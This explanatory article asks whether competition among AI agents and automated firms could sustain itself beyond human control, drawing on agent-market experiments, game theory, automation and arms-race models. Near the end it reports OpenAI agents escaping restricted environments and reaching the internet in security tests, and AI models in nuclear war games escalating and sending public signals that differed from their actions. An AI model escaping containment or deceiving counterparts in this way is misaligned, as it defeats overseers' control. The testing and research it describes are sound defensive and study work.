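# Self-sustaining competition among automated agents and human control

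## What the question asks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other systems. For example, where a chatbot would only list cheap flights to Lisbon, an agent can pick one, fill in the passenger details and pay. Agents can deal with other agents as easily as with people, and businesses can let them make decisions that managers used to make. Since about 2016, several writers on economics and AI have asked what happens if businesses hand over many more of these decisions. They worry that firms that do so will outcompete firms that do not, and that the resulting competition will then continue without human direction, perhaps past the point where people could stop it.

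### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a small market of this kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran it for one week in December 2025 among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the standing instructions for a Claude agent with $100 to spend on that employee's behalf. A program then looped through the agents at random in a workplace chat channel, and each agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn.

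From that point nobody intervened, and the agents did not ask their owners to approve prices or purchases. In the run that the company honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods. One employee found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic ran three more copies of the market in parallel, without exchanging any goods, to find out whether the quality of an agent matters. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, then the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken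 folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices.

People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

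The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade things from their closets, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. The experiment is decent evidence that agents can complete ordinary trades unsupervised and that the better agent gets the better price, but it provides little evidence about what agents do when a firm's survival depends on them.

### The terms

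An automated firm is a business in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. In an automated vending-machine business, for example, agents choose the snacks, set the prices and order the refills, while the owner only collects the profit. An automated firm can employ hundreds of human drivers, but a factory full of robots is not an automated firm if a human manager makes the decisions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, note that OpenAI divides AI development into five stages, with agents that can act for a user over several days in the third and systems that can function as whole organisations in the fifth.

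Two cafés on one street can illustrate most of the other terms. Both close on Sundays until one starts to open and takes some of the other's regulars. The second café must then open too or keep losing customers. Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, market share or security that a competitor suffers if it does not match a rival's move.

In an invented example, each café earns 100 a week while both close on Sundays. If one opens alone, it earns 120 and the other earns 70. If both open, they serve much the same customers over seven days, pay more wages and earn 90 each. A café earns more by opening whatever its rival does: 120 rather than 100 if the rival stays closed, and 90 rather than 70 if the rival opens. So both open, and each earns 90 instead of 100. This outcome is an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its own conduct alone. Both cafés would earn more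 if they both closed on Sundays again, but one that closed alone would earn only 70.

An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to others and that the actor doesn't take into account. The bread van now wakes the neighbours at five on Sunday mornings, and the hour of sleep they lose doesn't appear in either café's accounts.

Feedback occurs when the result of a process acts back on its cause. Positive feedback amplifies a change. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the sound, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the loop repeats until the loudspeaker howls within a second or two. Negative feedback damps a change, as a thermostat does when it cuts the heating in a warm room. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here, since positive feedback can be ruinous and negative feedback can be welcome. The cafés could show both kinds. If every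 extra hour at one prompts an extra hour at the other, that is positive feedback. The rising wage bill is negative feedback, because it makes each further hour less worthwhile.

### Three tests

"Self-sustaining" and "out of control" cover at least three different conditions, and a claim about competing agents can be right about one of them and wrong about the others.

The simplest part of the question is whether the competition persists if any one participant leaves or changes its mind. Competition among a city's three hundred cafés would persist, but competition between only two cafés would end if one closed for good.

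Closed production, which is far more demanding, replaces all its own inputs without human labour or human purchases. These inputs include everything that wears out or runs down, so for automated firms they include power stations, the chips that the agents run on and the machines that make the chips. The definition rules out dependence on human purchases because a factory with no workers still depends on people if they are its only customers. Closed production can include sales to people, as long as it could continue if they stopped buying.

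Human control is the ability of people, acting alone or through institutions such as courts and parliaments, to change or stop a process without suffering losses they can't bear. The limit on losses matters most, because a government could end online fraud by shutting down the internet, but nobody would say it therefore has online fraud under control.

Competition is self-sustaining in a weak sense if it passes the test of persistence, and in a strong sense if it also rests on closed production. Whether it is out of human control is a separate question, because people can lose control of something that depends on them and keep control of something that doesn't. A chess league carries on when any one player resigns, but it depends entirely on people to play the games, book the halls and pay the fees. A forest renews itself from seed, soil, rain and sunlight without human labour, and a crew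 with chainsaws can still fell it. English spelling would vanish if people stopped writing English, yet no reformer has managed to overhaul it without more disruption than the public would accept.

Anthropic's market had mixed results on the same three tests. With 69 agents, it would very probably have continued without any one of them, though Anthropic did not test this. It was nowhere near closed production, because the agents made nothing and only reallocated goods that people already owned, using money the company supplied. The company could also have ended it at any moment. The most striking feature of the week was that no person approved any deal, but this does not settle any of the tests. The employees had given up supervising each trade, which is much less than giving up the power to stop the trading.

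### Where the question came from

The question in its present form is about ten years old. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, a blog post of 30 May 2016, described an economy that drifts away from human purposes until automated companies trade only with one another. In September 2018 the economist Anton Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* presented a model that treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources and supply labour or other services, and discussed what this would mean for policy. On 31 March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay on processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. It cites Alexander's post as earlier thinking along the same lines. In January 2025 *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues,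 argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence over economies, cultures and states even if AI replaced people slowly.

### How far agents act in the economy in late 2026

Shopping offers some of the clearest figures, and they are small. *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that AI agents bought about $20 million of goods between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, through Link, the digital wallet of the payment company Stripe. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days of 2025, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), so the agents' purchases equalled about one dollar in every two thousand of that total.

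The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and Link handles only some of the agent purchases that go through Stripe. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates more broadly that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their total value. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports both this estimate and Stripe's caveat about Link. The share can be even smaller outside retail. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that about 500 of some 320 million Uber rides and orders came through agents in the last week of October.

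Stripe's figures in the same article show daily agent spending through Link rising almost eightyfold between early September and mid-November, though Stripe had not disclosed the starting sum and the service was only weeks old. On Black Friday, agents spent 95% more through Link than on the Friday before. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* compares this with a measurement by the software company Adobe, which found that all online retail spending in the United States rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two Fridays. Human shoppers therefore seem to have increased their spending more than the agents did.

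Coin-Turk also reports a count of a different kind of traffic, made by Allium, a firm that analyses blockchain data. Allium found 68.3 million payments by agents on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each. Payments of that size would fit agents that buy data or computing by the request, but the totals do not show what the money bought. Payment records also leave out most of the work that agents do inside firms, such as writing software. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) says organisations are deploying agents rapidly.

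Few of the new shopping services give an agent as much freedom as Anthropic's employees gave theirs. OpenAI opened its ChatGPT Wallet to a limited group of American subscribers on 13 November 2026, and users must confirm every purchase, for instance with a fingerprint, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). Under a scheme Walmart announced on 21 October, customers approve each order unless they choose to let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop. Muse had more than ten million active users in November, according to Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026).

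## Competition that continues whoever takes part

Andrew Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) as a process among several agents with a "robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps". The agents can be people, companies or AI systems. For example, if one of three hundred competing cafés closes, the rest go on competing, and it hardly matters which one closed.

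Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route and the others follow, but who is in front changes along the way. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. He thinks the same may be true of some dangerous processes involving AI, where shutting down or correcting one company's system would not stop the process, and changing the conditions for everyone might even be easier.

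The walk only shows recovery from a temporary disturbance. Persistent competition has to continue after a participant leaves permanently, which is a harder condition to meet. A group of four walkers would not last through many such departures.

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop, meaning negative feedback that corrects deviations. He takes competitive pressure to be that loop in an economy. Faster producers outcompete slower ones, so production speeds up no matter which jobs companies automate first. In his Production Web stories, automated companies come to trade mainly with one another whether software replaces managers or engineers first. The stories illustrate the loop but don't measure its strength in any real market.

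Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent with aims of its own. Competition among cafés, for example, has no plan, and nobody can bargain with it.

A RAAP also differs from a bad equilibrium. An equilibrium can depend entirely on who the participants are. For example, two old rivals may each go to the park on Tuesdays because the other will be there with a chessboard, and the habit ends when one of them moves away. A RAAP continues when its participants change, and it can be in motion, as the walk is. It also need not be bad. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply better regulation of AI, which he regards as a RAAP that would protect people.

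Competition requires no agreement among its participants and can continue even if all of them dislike it. This distinguishes it from a conspiracy, whose members agree on an aim and can call the plan off. Critch cites Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which is about situations that raise the question "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?"

The definition sets no threshold for how strong the tendency must be, so even a bakery queue probably qualifies. Calling competition a RAAP therefore explains little unless we also know what keeps the competition going. The two main candidates from economic theory are incentives and market selection.

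### Incentives

Suppose two lenders use AI agents to approve loans, and each employs people to review the agents' decisions before any money goes out. A lender that removes its reviewers pays fewer salaries and answers applicants in a minute, so it takes customers from the other. If both lenders remove their reviewers, neither is faster than its rival, and both lose money on bad loans that a reviewer would have caught. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions.

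| | B keeps review | B removes review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| **A removes review** | A 12, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

The lenders are in the same position as the two cafés. Each earns more without reviewers, whether the other keeps its reviewers (12 rather than 10) or drops them (7 rather than 4), so both drop them and earn 7.

This reasoning applies whoever runs the two lenders. A new chief executive faces the same four outcomes, and so does an AI agent that has taken over the job. Even an aligned agent, meaning one that does what the people it serves want, will remove the reviewers if its owner wants profit. Two agents that obey their owners perfectly can therefore leave both owners 3 million worse off.

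The game makes the outcome look more certain than it often is, because the lenders play only once. If they played every year and could see each other's conduct, each could threaten to remove its own reviewers for good as soon as the other did. A lender that broke the truce would gain 2 in the first year and lose 3 in every later year. The truce therefore pays for any lender that values next year's profit at 40% or more of this year's, as nearly every solvent business does.

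But such truces are fragile. A lender cannot easily see whether a rival's reviewers still read anything, and with fifty lenders, cheaters are harder to spot and the threat is harder to make believable.

A regulator can change the payoffs directly by fining lenders that lend without review. With a fine of 4, a lender that removes its reviewers earns 8 against a careful rival and 3 against a careless one. It would earn 10 and 4 by keeping them, so both lenders keep their reviewers. A fine of 2.5 deters a lender that expects its rival to be careful (10 against 9.5), but not one that expects its rival to be careless (4 against 4.5). There are then two equilibria, one where both lenders keep their reviewers and a worse one where both remove them. A believable joint announcement could move the lenders from the worse equilibrium to the better one.

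### Market selection

Incentives only affect people who respond to them. A founder might keep her reviewers because she believes in having them, and accept 4 million a year while her rival makes 12 million. Her firm would still be subject to market selection, in which firms that earn more grow and those that earn less disappear, whatever their founders intend.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is the classic statement of the idea. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller chose it for a good reason. Profit plays the same role for firms as petrol does for the travellers, so firms that make profits survive, whether through skill or luck, and firms that make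 losses disappear.

Under Alchian's condition, which is weaker than people often assume, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. If every lender employs reviewers, none of them is at a competitive disadvantage for doing so. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of later work, Blume and Easley (2007) make the related point that selection can only favour conduct already present in the economy. At least one lender must therefore operate without reviewers before the process can start.

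The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modeled how the competition would then continue. In their model, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, so the most profitable firms eventually dominate. Suppose the two lenders start with 100 million each and reinvest everything, with the careful lender earning 4% a year and the other 12%. The careful lender's share of their combined capital falls from half to just under a third after ten years, and to just under a tenth after thirty. This decline is slow, and the careful lender still survives by Alchian's standard because it never makes a loss.

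Nelson and Winter assumed fixed prices and technology that every firm can use. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that the result can fail once prices respond to what firms do. How profitable each type of firm is then depends on how much capital the other types have, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Market power weakens selection as well. In 1951, Stephen Enke, an early defender of the argument, limited it to firms in active competition, excluding isolated monopolies. A monopolist can use its high profits to pay for reviewers if it wants to. A reader of Critch's essay raised a similar objection to his stories, that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can turn against a company that automates too much.

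Patient owners can also protect a firm. The reinvestment argument assumes that a firm must fund itself from its earnings, but a family or foundation can accept low returns for decades and put in more money after a bad year. Outside investors can also keep an unprofitable firm going as long as they have money and mistakenly expect it to become profitable.

High average profits do not guarantee survival, either. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that owners who maximise the expected value of their dividends take so much money out of the firm that a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Similarly, removing review could raise the lenders' profits in nine years out of ten and ruin them in the tenth, in which case selection would favour lenders that kept review.

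Regulation can reverse the direction of selection. Alchian imagined travellers choosing roads at random when only one road has petrol. He noted that if the petrol were moved to another road, different travellers would get through, although none had changed course. Similarly, a law that denied a licence to any lender without human reviewers would favour the lenders that kept them. Selection is therefore a good reason to expect automation to spread among thousands of small firms with thin margins, but a much weaker one where a few rich companies dominate the market or a strict regulator sets the rules.

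### The layoff trap

In 2026, researchers built a formal model of competing firms that replace workers with AI. Unemployed workers buy less, so the firms that lay them off also lose customers. In the model, the firms keep replacing workers even though every firm understands this harm.

The model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers. Each firm has the same number of tasks and chooses a share α of them to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as the share grows, and integrating one more task costs kα. Workers spend a share λ of their income in this market. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost income, from new work or from benefits. Each automated task therefore removes spending of

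ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The externality arises because the firms divide customers' spending equally among themselves. The firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N in sales. Its rivals lose the rest. The firm goes on automating until the cost of integrating one more task equals its own net gain, so that kα = s − ℓ/N. If the firms could jointly maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop where kα = s − ℓ. Hence

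- automation when each firm decides alone: α = (s − ℓ/N)/k
- automation that maximises joint profit: α = (s − ℓ)/k
- the excess: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

with every share held between 0 and 1. The excess is zero for a single firm, which bears the whole loss itself, and it grows with the number of firms. If N is no larger than ℓ/s, no firm automates at all.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 50, so s = 50. Displaced workers recover half their income, and workers spend 80% of their income in the market, so ℓ = 40. Suppose also that k = 100.

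| Number of firms | Automated when each decides alone | Automated for the highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 10% |
| 100 | 49.6% | 10% |

With ten firms, each ends up about 6 per task worse off, averaged over all its tasks, than if none had automated. If they had all stopped at 10% automation, each would have been 0.5 better off. Yet a single firm that kept all its workers while the other nine automated would be almost 17 worse off. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so learning about the trap doesn't change that choice. The competition would also persist if one of the ten firms left, since the others would only reduce automation from 46% to 45.6%.

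In the model, better AI makes the excess larger. If AI also produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates ahead of its rivals can take some of their market share. All the firms try this, so the gains cancel out.

Most of the remedies the researchers consider fall short, and some have no effect on automation because they don't change whether it is profitable for a firm to automate one more task. A universal basic income adds the same amount to customers' spending however many tasks a firm automates. It raises people's minimum income, but it also raises profits, which can draw new firms into the market, and more firms means more excess automation. A tax on profits takes the same percentage however much a firm automates, so the most profitable choice stays the most profitable.

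Other measures shrink the excess. Retraining raises η, which reduces the lost spending. If workers own part of their firm, they spend some of the profit in the market, but no firm would share its profits voluntarily, since it would bear the full cost and gain only a fraction of the extra sales. Falling wages make AI less attractive, but they remove the excess entirely only when workers earn hardly more than the AI costs. An agreement among M of the N firms leaves an excess of ℓ(1 − M/N)/k, so every firm has to join to eliminate it, and each member would gain by cheating.

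The remedy that works in the model is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the task costs other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

With ten firms in the example, the tax is 36. A firm that automates a task now saves 50, pays 36 in tax and loses 4 in sales, which leaves 10. This equals the combined gain to all the firms, so each stops automating at 10%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would raise η and allow it to lower the tax later. If AI is more productive than workers, the tax has to be higher, because it must also cancel the incentive to pursue market share.

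The researchers' claim that only such a tax can eliminate the problem is too strong even for their own model. Their formula gives no excess if displaced workers recover all their income (η = 1), though they note that past waves of layoffs have left workers with large, lasting losses. A legal cap of 10% on automation would also produce the best joint result in the example. Unlike a voluntary agreement, the tax and the cap bind every firm.

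The model covers one market and one period, and all its firms are alike. Its authors think these simplifications understate the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. They also concede that displaced workers find new jobs over time, that layoffs on the necessary scale have not happened, and that a country could drive automation abroad if it were the only one to tax it. Their measure of welfare counts money and misses part of the benefit of cheaper goods. The model has no central bank, and a real one would probably cut interest rates if spending collapsed. The model is much better evidence that the incentive exists than that the losses would be large.

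For human control, the important feature is who can act. No firm in the model can stop the automation, but a tax office can.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

A case from 2011 shows that a process can sustain itself with very simple software. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a colleague went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

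The new copies belonged to two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Eisen watched the prices and worked out that once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin.

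Each rule makes some sense alone. Together they raised the price by about 26.8% in each daily round (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684), doubling it roughly every three days. Any two multipliers with a product greater than 1 would have had a similar effect. If profnath had undercut by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen.

The figures in Eisen's account are consistent except for one price. When he first looked, bordeebook's price must have been about $2.2 million, and ten rounds from there give $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes CNN's report that he watched from 8 to 18 April, which is ten days, or one round a day. But Eisen recalls seeing $3,536,675.57 by the end of his second day, and that price is two rounds above the first, so either the programs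 ran an extra round or he saw it a day later than he remembered.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so its program was evidently still running. Eisen writes only that somebody noticed, but The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that it was profnath, which fits the order of the price changes. If profnath had corrected the price but not its rule, the book would have passed a million dollars again after 38 more rounds, so a lasting fix also required someone to change the rule.

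The loop ran for at least ten days without a human decision, but it was not persistent competition, because it needed both sellers and one of them could end it. Profnath also lost nothing by abandoning a price that almost nobody would pay, whereas a lender's profit would fall from 7 million to 4 million if it restored its reviewers and its rival did not.

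## Arms races between AI developers and between states

The two booksellers' programs raised their prices only in reaction to each other, and rival states can build up weapons in much the same way. An arms race is a competition in which each side's buildup gives the other a reason to build up further.

An arms race differs from a race to a finish line, which ends when somebody arrives. After Roald Amundsen's party reached the South Pole in December 1911, nobody else could be first. An arms race has no such end, since a country with forty battleships can always build another. It also differs from ordinary rivalry, in which both sides can do well at once. Two bakeries on a street may both make a good living, but a hundred tanks that would protect a country against fifty are little use against a thousand.

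AI developers compete for customers as other firms do, and governments want AI for their armed forces partly because rival governments want it. Some people also think one side could win outright. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Anyone who believes this has a much stronger reason to keep racing than a firm that only wants next year's customers.

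### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. If x and y are the arms of two countries that are otherwise alike, then

- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The term dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and the coefficient a measures how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup. The grievance term, g, represents a reason for arming that would remain even if the rival had no weapons. A negative g represents goodwill.

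Suppose k = 0.9, a = 1 and g = 1. When each country has 10 units of arms, its rival's arms push its stock up by 9, its grievance pushes it up by 1, and the burden of its own arms pulls it down by 10, so neither stock changes. In general, this equilibrium is g/(a − k). If k is 1.1 instead, the formula gives −10, which is impossible because a stock of arms can't be negative. Each unit of arms then adds more to the rival's stock than its burden takes from the owner's, so both stocks grow without limit.

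| Years after both countries start with no arms | Arms of each, k = 0.9 | Arms of each, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |

One country can stop the runaway race alone, without disarming. If it lowers its k to 0.8 while its rival stays at 1.1, the stocks settle at 15 and 17.5. The race runs away only if the product of the two reaction coefficients is greater than the product of the two burden coefficients, and 1.1 × 0.8 is only 0.88. The booksellers' multipliers had a similar threshold. The country that lowers its k has to accept being somewhat weaker than its rival, which a government that fears invasion may refuse to do.

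A single country has much less influence in a larger group. Suppose ten countries each react to every other country's arms with a k of 0.2. Each country's nine rivals then exert a combined pull of 1.8, well above the burden of 1. If one country disarms for good, each of the others still has eight rivals and a pull of 1.6, so the race goes on, which makes it persistent competition. A race between two countries isn't persistent in this sense, because when one disarms completely, the other's arms fall to the single unit that its grievance supports.

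Richardson compared the equations with military spending before the First World War. The yearly increase in the two European alliances' combined spending rose almost linearly with the total, but he had only four yearly increases to compare. He said the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, whereas a program that follows a fixed rule keeps reacting until it reaches a limit written into it.

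### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one of n competing teams builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

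The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams didn't finish first. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and no more than a disaster when e is 1.

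Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leading team is ahead by 0.4. If the leader took every precaution, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6, and it would prefer a 60% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4. To overtake it now, the other team would have to abandon safety and make disaster certain, so it no longer gains by trying. The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

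If the teams know only their own capabilities, a team with capability c chooses a safety of c/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If they don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose µ/(en), also up to 1. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from the paper's formulas for µ = 2, where capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

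| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Adding teams usually increases it, but if µ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

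Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't limit its risk-taking to races in which it is weak or closely matched, so cutting safety also endangers the races it would have won anyway. But complete openness can be safer than partial secrecy. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

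The model assumes that safety always slows development, and it has no regulator, no second attempt and no way for a team to drop out. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a race that lasts many rounds, in which developers that skip precautions move faster but risk setbacks and punishment. When the prize is close, developers that ignore safety win, and society is worse off. When the prize is far off, the outcome depends much more on how likely the setbacks and punishment are. Under some long-term conditions, society does better if developers take more risks, so safety rules that help in a short race can do harm in a longer one by delaying the benefits.

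### Doubts about the race picture

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. It encourages developers to take fewer precautions and makes it harder for rivals to discuss shared dangers. It can also start a real race, because a government that believes it is behind will try to catch up. In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. In Richardson's equations, a government responds to the stock of arms it believes its rival has.

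Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a different objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). A country can become safer by getting ahead in an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They can all get there if they walk carefully, but a person who sprints may drown along with everyone else, so sprinting can be a mistake even if someone else has already started.

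Armstrong and colleagues' model is consistent with much of this objection. A developer that would benefit almost as much from a rival's safe AI as from its own has an enmity close to 0. With two teams, an enmity of 0.1 and a µ of 2, the risk is 10% if teams know only their own capabilities and 5% if they also know each other's. So the model supports a fear of racing only to the extent that the participants dread each other's success. Grace's point is weaker for a participant who thinks the risk of disaster is low, or who would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

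*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI into use for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this within five years at 16.6% if governments and companies took no further measures. This risk tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

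A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, though it is far less severe than the end of human control. The experts thought that five other risks, but not competitive dynamics, would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic countermeasures.

### When machines make the moves

Automation shortens each round of a race. The two booksellers competed at one round a day, so they had more than a month before their corrected price could pass a million dollars again, but they would have had only 38 seconds at one round a second.

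Speed matters especially in computer security, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in the same software. If AI agents find flaws within minutes, a defender that waits for a person to approve each repair may lose to an attacker that needs no approval. Both sides therefore have a reason to remove people from the process, much as the two lenders did with their reviewers. But defence can also make further attacks harder in a way that has no equivalent with battleships, because once everyone has repaired a flaw, no attacker can use it again.

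OpenAI tested its defences in September 2026 by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, after a research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI also said it found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding its activity.

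One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Agents may find flaws very quickly, but the repairs still have to reach users' computers.

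War games can show how AI systems react to one another when the simulated stakes are high. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Occasionally, the game accidentally escalated a model's action by replacing it with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

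Players used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield rather than for cities, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. When one side made a nuclear move, the other reduced its aggression only 25% of the time. A player's move reached all-out nuclear war three times, but twice this was because the accident rule had escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

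Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

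The same scenario led to very different results with different models. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played it for 40 turns, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling, such as raising alert levels. So the escalation was not agent-agnostic in Critch's sense, and a developer could in principle change it by changing the model. The games were also artificial. They had winners and losers, in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its chance might not come again, and no model had anything to lose.

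A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates of nuclear choices. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country was making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models.

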